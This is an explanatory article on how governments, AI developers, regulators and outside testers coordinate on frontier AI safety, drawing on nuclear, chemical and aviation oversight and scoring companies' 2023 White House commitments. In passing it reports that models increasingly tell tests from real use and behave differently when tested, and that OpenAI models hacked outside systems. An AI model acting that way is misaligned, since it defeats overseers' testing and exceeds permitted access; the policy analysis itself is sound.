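# How governments, companies and regulators coordinate on AI safety and transparency

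## Who has to cooperate on AI safety, and why can no party do it alone?

Coordination on AI safety means that governments, AI companies, regulators and independent testers work together to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, and to let people outside the companies check that it does not. Most of this work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones now in use. Developers are the companies that train and release these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

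The harms at issue include cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape their operators' control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, reports that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers had the models, but government laboratories probably know more about whether a given answer would bring a novice closer to a working weapon, and the public had little means of checking the tests or the safeguards. The parties can cooperate in many ways, from public promises that no law enforces to licences that a government may refuse.

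### What each party knows, can compel and wants

Developers know the most about their models, including what data a model learned from, which safety problems turned up during training and how it scored on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers keep much of this private. The leading companies also run models internally that are more capable than the ones they sell. Outsiders cannot easily reproduce the evidence, because training a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

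A developer has no legal power over anyone else, but it decides who may examine its models and on what terms, unless a law limits that choice. It wants revenue and a lead over its rivals, and it also wants to avoid being blamed for a disaster. These aims can conflict. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of those warnings from the newspaper.

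Most leading developers now publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework gives outsiders commitments to hold the company to, but the company writes it itself, and frameworks differ in the risks they cover.

Executive governments, meaning presidents, ministries and security agencies, hold classified knowledge of threats. The taskforce that advises on US government testing includes the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* from NIST, the standards agency within the US Commerce Department. A company can measure how well its model explains a piece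 of weapons physics, but it may have no way of telling whether the explanation would save a hostile state a week or ten years.

Governments also have legal power and can use it quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, an unprecedented use of export controls according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the restriction about three weeks later, DW reported. Governments' aims are less settled. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order, commits the administration to security, rapid deployment and "global AI dominance" all at once. Officials with that mixture of aims have a stake in the companies they judge when those companies are from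 their own country, and they are open to regulatory capture, the tendency of an overseer to serve the industry it oversees.

Regulators are the agencies that apply a particular law. They want companies to comply with it, and within its scope they can demand documents and punish breaches. But showing that a law applies can be hard. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a paper on models that companies use only in-house, finds that regulators need certain facts to show that a law applies, but lack the authority to demand those facts until they have shown it.

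Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes as the emerging standard. A regulator that suspects a company has an unreleased model above this threshold needs the training records to prove it, but may have no right to see them without that proof. New York's disclosure statements and the incident reports under the European Union's code of practice help somewhat, but neither shows a regulator what normal internal use looks like, so it may learn of an accident without knowing what happened in the months before.

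Government testing institutes are public bodies that examine models and generally do not make law. The two that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a US testing centre in the Commerce Department. The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has gone by the initials CAISSI since autumn 2026. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

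This comes closest to combining a developer's evidence with a government's knowledge of threats. But the US centre works through agreements with the companies and has little power to compel them. It also has a small budget, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The article also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. An institute's access to models depends on the companies' goodwill, and its reputation for sound measurement depends on its distance from politics.

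External evaluators are organisations outside both company and government that test models or audit a developer's safety practices. They know how to test, but they see only what the developer lets them see and cannot compel it to do anything. They are useful because their findings can be more credible than those of a developer or government. A developer that tests its own model has an interest in a pass, and a government keen on its national industry may share that interest, whereas an evaluator depends on its reputation for getting things right. This argument is weaker if the developer is also the evaluator's main source of income. It is also unclear who would pay for evaluation in the first place. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) summarises a panel at which the Japanese policy scholar Hiroki Hibuka doubted that executives would seek verification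 without a clear economic benefit.

Civil society consists of the advocacy groups, universities, foundations and journalists who speak for people affected by AI. They know something about its effects outside the laboratory, but can influence decisions only through persuasion and publicity. They tend to want evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions. Knight, who heads a foundation, complains in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* that governments and funders take large risks based on information from the companies they are trying to govern, while civil society groups struggle to find technical expertise.

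### Information asymmetry

Knight's complaint describes an information asymmetry, in which one party knows much more than those who must judge it. Belfield wrote in 2024 that, until recently, governments learned of a new leading model when the company announced it or chose to tell them sooner. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes the worst case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know it exists. It proposes protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles.

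Outsiders can learn little from a company that publishes a lot. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the most influential developers as "extremely opaque on critical topics" and calls for information that outsiders can read and verify. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of the models they use internally.

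Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this information. Bengio and colleagues mention intellectual property, competitive position and the security of the models, and a detailed account of how a tester got a model to help with a weapon would be dangerous. Governments keep secrets too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the US government did not publish its June 2026 order to Anthropic, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not release it. Keeping a test secret makes it harder to cheat, but also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the test is any good.

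Full disclosure would leave another gap, because developers do not fully understand their own models. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested. Some of what the public would like to know is therefore not in a company's files, and finding it out requires access to the model as well as to documents.

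### Two developers and a decision to test

Competition would be a problem even with full transparency. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, while much of the harm from an unsafe release falls on people who are neither customers nor shareholders of the company responsible.

Two developers, A and B, each have a new model and must choose between testing it fully and releasing it early, without knowing what the other will choose. The payoffs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and at first only their ranking matters.

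| | B tests fully | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A releases early | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by releasing early. If B releases early, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by releasing early. A therefore gets one more point by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release early and get 2 each, when both could have had 3 by testing. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. A promise to test doesn't change the outcome, because the numbers in the table stay the same. The table also leaves out the public's losses from a bad release.

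Formal models of AI races assume the same kind of advantage. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), two teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and the team that skips safety work saves the cost of that work and moves faster. At one and a half times its rival's speed, it takes 60 percent of the market.

Now add a law. A developer that releases early pays a penalty F if the authorities detect it, which happens with probability p. On average, early release then costs pF. Against a rival that tests, it yields 4 − pF, and testing is better when 3 > 4 − pF. Against a rival that releases early, it yields 2 − pF, and testing is better when 1 > 2 − pF. Both conditions reduce to

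pF > 1.

If the authorities catch one early release in four (p = 0.25), the penalty F must exceed 4, which is more than a lone early release earns. If they catch one in twenty, F must exceed 20. A law that caps the penalty at 3 works only if the authorities catch more than a third of early releases.

Disclosure, outside testing, incident reports and whistleblowers all raise p, the chance that somebody notices an untested release. The law sets F, the penalty. If there is no penalty, pF is zero however much the public can see, and even a huge penalty achieves little if nobody can detect the offence. A government can set F by statute on its own, but developers hold most of what determines p, and only a competent tester can turn their records and models into a finding that would survive a challenge.

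The example misleads in ways that matter for policy. First, its payoffs may be wrong. If two of them were swapped, so that both developers get 4 when both test and a lone early releaser gets 3, A would do better to test if B tests, and to release early only if B releases early. This is a Stag Hunt, a game in which each player will cooperate if it trusts the other to. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as Prisoner's Dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as Stag Hunts. If A believes that B will test with probability q, testing yields 4q + (1 − q) and early release yields 3q + 2(1 − q), so A should test whenever q is above one half. Credible evidence that B is testing is therefore enough to make testing A's better choice, without any penalty, so transparency alone is worth much more than the first table suggests.

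Real developers also compete again with every new model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race that lasted at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Players could choose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

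Raising the ceiling from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often people played Unsafe, but their rivals' moves made a large difference. When a player was level in the race and had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move nearly doubled the estimated odds of an Unsafe reply. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks. The participants were not companies, and these patterns come from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that a bigger F always makes players more cautious, and to think that the conduct of whoever moves first matters a lot.

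Customers can also punish failures. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which unsafe players may be exposed at each step, and treats this exposure as a simple form of regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a team found to be careless earns nothing because nobody adopts its product. Lost sales add to the penalty F without any law, but they still depend on the chance of detection p, because customers can't respond to a risk they haven't heard of. Even customers who know about the risk may keep buying if the harm falls on somebody else.

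### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- 2023: Leading developers make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. In November, governments meet at Bletchley Park in Britain.
- May 2024: Developers sign further commitments in Seoul.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic agree to US government testing, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.
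- September 2024: The EU is consulting on its code of practice.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- April 2026: Anthropic previews a model that finds complex software flaws, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.
- May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign US testing agreements.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump orders a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities.
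- 12 June 2026: Washington restricts two Anthropic models for about three weeks.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign a White House accord on self-policing.

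## What forms can joint safety work take, and how have they fared in other industries?

Companies and those who oversee them can work together on safety in six main ways. In a voluntary commitment, a company publicly promises to do something the law doesn't require. In a negotiated testing agreement, it lets an outside body examine its product on terms both sides accept. Companies can also set up and pay for an industry safety body that inspects them all. Under co-regulation, the law sets the duties and the regulated companies help write the detailed rules. Mandatory disclosure requires companies to report certain facts, but not to be any safer. Under licensing, a company needs government permission before releasing a product.

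| | Who writes the standard? | Who checks? | Who sees the results? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The companies, sometimes with a government | Usually the company itself | The public, if the company publishes them | Bad publicity |
| Negotiated testing agreement | The company and the testers | The testers | The company and the testers | The company decides what to fix |
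| Industry safety body | The member companies | The body's inspectors | The members, sometimes insurers or a regulator | Pressure from other members, dearer insurance, expulsion |
| Co-regulation | Legislators, then companies and regulator together | The regulator, often from company records | The regulator, and the public in part | Orders and fines |
| Mandatory disclosure | Legislators decide what companies must report | The regulator checks the reports, outsiders judge them | The regulator, the public or both | Fines for silence or false reports |
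| Licensing | The regulator | The regulator or people it appoints | The regulator and the applicant | No permission to sell |

AI already has something close to each of the six forms. The White House pledges of 2023 were voluntary commitments, the US testing centre works through negotiated agreements, and several developers belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The EU's code of practice is co-regulation, New York has a disclosure law, and Washington's June 2026 order to Anthropic imposed a licence. These arrangements are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent accidents. Other industries have decades of experience, though mostly with mixtures of the six.

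### Nuclear power

In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards, on top of stricter government rules. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, another commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) describes how INPO worked.

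INPO inspected each of the 66 American nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing their report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how the plant trained staff and corrected mistakes. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

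Once a year INPO's president met privately with the heads of the 26 utilities and showed them every site's grade, which the public did not see. Grades ran from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems bad enough to trigger a shutdown. About 40 percent of sites had a 1, 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting.

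The utilities' mutual insurer could also see the ratings, and it charged well-rated plants lower premiums. It required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried to leave INPO. INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were asleep on the job. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. When the utility proposed a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO seldom needed to involve the government in this way. By 2000 it had shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant only twice.

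The utilities' chief executives sit on the board of INPO, the body that grades them, which looks circular. According to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry oversees INPO but gave it "ample authority" to press individual members for change. INPO could also afford good inspectors. It matched industry salaries and had a budget of $99 million in 2010, about ten times what the US testing centre for AI now gets. In 2026 it had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

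Safety at nuclear plants improved. The oil spill commission reports far fewer emergency reactor shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because it inspected every plant, leaving no uninspected group for comparison, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too soft and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

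### The chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members.

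The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing waste, but it could meet that requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which nobody outside had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never used its power to expel members.

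*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. The comparison was possible because a federal law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms up to 1996. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

Since some chemicals are much more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted each by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. A facility's total was

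E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

where e is the pounds of each chemical released and w is its weight. They then estimated E*, the emissions they would expect from a facility of that size in that line of business, and used the difference E − E*, put on a standard scale, as its score. A positive score meant that the facility was dirtier than comparable ones. Averaging these scores gave a score for each firm, and the yearly fall in that score measured its improvement.

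Firms that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that compared each firm with itself over time, but that analysis relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that membership slowed improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Emissions are only part of what the codes covered, and the study did not measure accidents or worker safety.

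King and Lenox blame opportunism. If an association cannot keep bad performers out, they join to benefit from its reputation, which economists call adverse selection. If it cannot check what members do, they can adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive parts, which is moral hazard. The code can even make matters worse by making careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders.

Toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry as a whole nevertheless fell by nearly half over the decade. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The disclosure law probably added to that pressure, but it applied to members and non-members alike, so the study cannot isolate its effect. In response to the findings, the industry said it had since replaced the codes with a new management system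 and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King concludes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programmes tend to use outside checkers and be backed by pressure from governments or campaigners.

Some voluntary schemes have ended much worse. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to foresee what falling house prices would do to them.

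### Responsive regulation

The theory of responsive regulation would predict the difference between the nuclear and chemical programmes. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the theory in their 1992 book, *Responsive Regulation*, where they picture a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is the wide base, which the regulator tries first and uses most. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then suspension and finally loss of the licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

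Starting with persuasion is cheap, and companies tend to be more open with a regulator that does not punish every fault. But a company can ignore persuasion without consequence unless the regulator can move on to penalties. The threat of harsh penalties therefore makes milder measures effective, even if the regulator almost never imposes the harsh ones. The regulator also needs intermediate penalties, because if its only option is to close a major company, it may never dare to do so, and the company will know this.

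King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO made it likely that somebody would notice a badly run plant, and the NRC and the insurer could impose serious penalties. Together these can satisfy the earlier condition that pF exceed 1, where p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. Responsible Care did little to raise either. But INPO also dealt with far fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. So although the comparison fits the theory, it cannot show that sanctions made the whole difference.

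### Aviation safety reports

Threatening people with penalties can also make them hide mistakes. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA flight 514 that December, but only people at United heard about it. The following year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots and others to report safety problems voluntarily. It soon decided that more people would report if somebody else received the reports, so it asked the space agency NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to collect them. NASA has run the resulting program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, since April 1976.

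Two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the person who sent it. NASA then removes the names, sends the identifying slip back as a receipt and destroys the original. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what the receipt is worth. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still find that the person broke the rules, but it will impose no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

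- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they reported within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

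By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports from aviation workers, 106,087 of them that year, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It had issued 7,436 safety alerts based on them, about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on the alerts, but people often do. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. The number of reports shows that aviation workers trust the reporting system, but not how many accidents it has prevented. A rise in reports could mean more mistakes or just more willingness to admit them.

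The immunity fits responsive regulation better than it first appears. The FAA gives up penalties for honest mistakes, which they do little to deter, in exchange for information it would otherwise never see. It still penalizes deliberate violations.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is a form of licensing, since no manufacturer may sell a new airliner in the United States without the FAA's approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) reports that the FAA's certification service had about 1,350 staff to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers, including about 40 in the office mainly responsible for Boeing's airliners. The FAA therefore lets manufacturers' employees carry out many tests and inspections on its behalf. These employees legally represent the FAA when doing this work, but the manufacturer pays their salaries.

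The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automated system called MCAS pushed the nose down after a single sensor failed. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that the system existed.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing employees with authority delegated by the FAA had raised important safety problems within the company but had not told the FAA, because no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of these employees said they had experienced "undue pressure". The report also found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

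The FAA's penalties against Boeing were small relative to the company's profits. In 2015 the agency settled two enforcement cases and 11 investigations for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement. The initial payment was about 0.015 percent of the more than $80 billion in gross profits Boeing made over the period in which most of the violations occurred.

The committee's staff attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry has much more at stake in a regulator's decisions than any ordinary citizen does, so it lobbies harder and tends to get the rules it wants. Capture can also happen without lobbying, when officials depend on a company for information, hope to work there, or come to see problems the way its engineers do. In a survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56 percent thought outside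 influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety.

Capture may not be the whole explanation. Congress had encouraged delegation for years, and a 2018 law required the FAA to reduce delays partly by making full use of delegation. An office of 40 people would also have struggled to check Boeing's work, however independent its staff were. But the criticism came from the Transportation Department's inspector general as well as one party's staff. The inspector general's report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), also found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that delegated employees were independent enough.

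Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. A December 2020 law made it illegal to put undue pressure on delegated employees and repealed parts of the 2018 law that had pushed for faster certification. Keeping delegation is defensible. Aviation authorities around the world use it because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than any official can. The FAA had relied on it for more than 50 years before the crashes.

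Safety oversight can also be independent within a single organisation. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, the US Navy gave one group responsibility for cost and schedule, another for approving designs and a third for enforcing safety rules. The Navy had been losing a submarine to non-combat causes about every three years, but by 2011 it had not lost one that was certified under the new system. However, it was not under pressure to bring a product to market before a competitor.

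Ayres and Braithwaite propose countering regulatory capture by letting public-interest groups see what the regulator sees and take part in its negotiations. INPO instead keeps its grades private, which makes it easier for executives to be frank with one another, but the public cannot tell whether INPO has become too lenient.

### Why AI may be different

AI changes much faster than nuclear power or aviation. American reactors sit at fixed sites and use a small number of known designs, and the 737 MAX was a variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the few companies able to train frontier models did so once or twice a year. Even at that pace, an inspector who came every two years would miss several models. Oil companies raised a similar objection to copying INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, because they keep moving to new places and adopting new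 equipment. But INPO also looks at how a company trains its people and deals with bad news, and inspectors could examine the same practices at an AI developer without starting again for every model.

The small number of developers should make oversight easier. Belfield estimates that governments need to watch only five to ten companies, and that many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have just one to three suppliers. A government could enforce a licence by limiting access to those chips to companies that follow its rules. But AI developers compete much more directly than American utilities did, so inspectors on loan would come from a company's closest rivals. A regulator may also hesitate to punish one of a handful of companies that its country depends on.

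It is also unclear whether AI developers have the same reason to police one another that nuclear utilities had. The utilities feared that one more meltdown could end the whole industry, and Rees called his book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. AI developers would share that fear if an accident at one company led governments to restrict them all, but they would have less reason to help prevent a rival's accident if it merely sent them the rival's customers. Such fears often arise only after a disaster. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that lasting international safety rules seldom come from foresight alone, and expects the same of AI. It recommends preparing agreements and technical tools beforehand, because a crisis tends to produce new rules quickly but does not reliably produce good ones.

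Measurement is a harder problem because AI has no agreed measure of safety, whereas inspectors can count emergency shutdowns at a reactor or pounds of arsenic from a factory. Belfield explains that governments use the computing power that went into a model as a stand-in for its danger, because they often learn what it can do only after training. That may be good enough for deciding which models deserve attention, but it is not much help to an insurer setting a premium or a regulator deciding whether to move from a warning to a fine. It would also be difficult to repeat King and Lenox's study for AI, so a weak industry code could go undetected for years.

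Frontier models also have no single purpose. The FAA sets stricter requirements for airliners than for small private planes because it knows roughly what each is for. But one AI model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, and people will use it in ways that nobody tested. This is a reason to rely less on a single approval before release and more on incident reports and disclosure, which can reveal problems afterward. But for the worst risks, such as help with biological weapons, discovering a problem after release may be too late.

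## What have AI companies promised governments, and have they kept the promises?

Leading AI companies have made three main sets of safety promises to governments: to the Biden White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to President Trump in September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the original signatories of all three.

| | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | White House Accord on Super Intelligence (2026) |
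|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | 16 companies at first, from several countries | 6 American companies |
| Main promises | Test models, share information, prevent theft, report to the public | Publish a safety framework and hold back models that remain too dangerous | Set up four layers of controls and checks |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 for the frameworks | None |
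| Penalty | None | None | None |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first set in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight promises:

- to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, with help from outsiders (this is called red-teaming)
- to share information about risks with governments and one another
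- to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them
- to report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests
- to study AI's risks to society
- to support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

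The original White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. In September 2023 the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until laws covered the same issues, and the promises remained in place after President Biden's successor rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

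### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues also made the first comprehensive assessment of whether the companies had kept these promises. They used the wording of the eight promises to write 30 yes-or-no questions. The promise on risks to society, for example, became four questions, one of which was whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. A company earned a point for each action that its own published documents showed it had taken by the end of 2024. Leaks and press reports did not count.

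Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363 of them, or 76 percent. That is well above the roughly 50 percent expected from random yes-or-no answers, but the scoring still involved a lot of judgement. The team settled the remaining cases by discussion and attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13. Scores also varied widely between promises:

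| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on problems such as climate change | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top figure is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models and so received full marks for labeling. Without the four labeling questions, the overall average would fall from 53 to about 47 percent. The paper has two figures for model weights because it inconsistently gives Palantir zero in one count and full marks in the other. In both counts, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on model weights.

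All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but only five reported their safety evaluations, a difference that the public reporting score does not show. Every company belonged to a consortium run by the US testing centre, but Wang and colleagues found only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, that shared non-public information with the government. Both did so through agreements that gave the centre access to their models.

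Some of the scoring was generous. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent compared with 41 percent for the other companies. The forum may help its members keep their promises, or companies that already do more safety work may be more likely to join. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, so their results can't show whether signing changed any company's behavior. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly so that outsiders can see what changed.

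### Do the scores measure conduct or publicity?

Apart from the promise to report publicly, the companies never agreed to publish evidence of what they had done. A company could guard its model weights very well and still score zero because it told nobody how. Secrecy may even be wise here, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. The low scores for security are poor evidence that security was bad.

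This objection is much weaker for some of the other promises. A reward scheme for people who find flaws is of little use if they don't know about it, yet half the companies showed no evidence of having one that covers AI. Even on security, Wang and colleagues found that, for each question, at least one company had published an acceptable answer. They infer that the others could probably disclose more without giving much away.

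The scores can also be too high, because companies earned points for what they wrote about themselves, much as members of Responsible Care assessed their own progress. OpenAI came first in the study, but according to the New York Times report mentioned earlier, its executives later disregarded warnings about security inside the company. Salesforce said it had kept the promise on reporting flaws because it had a reward scheme, but never specified that the scheme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues noticed that omission by reading closely, but they would have had no way to detect a company that claimed to have kept a promise and had done nothing.

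So the study is better evidence about transparency than about safety. Wang and colleagues think it fair to judge companies on their disclosures because the promises were public and prominent, and because the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They also argue that the public should be able to check whether future promises are kept, since one stated goal in 2023 was to increase public trust. Safety work that competitors can't see does little to reassure them either. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a developer does better to test if it thinks its rival will probably test too, and tests it doesn't know about can't affect that judgment. But a company could sometimes keep the evidence private by showing its defences to a government or an auditor that publishes only its verdict.

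### The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

In Seoul, companies made a promise that was easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below them, it would, in the extreme case, not develop or release the model. The 16 signatories that Wang and colleagues list include Zhipu from China, Mistral AI from France, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea.

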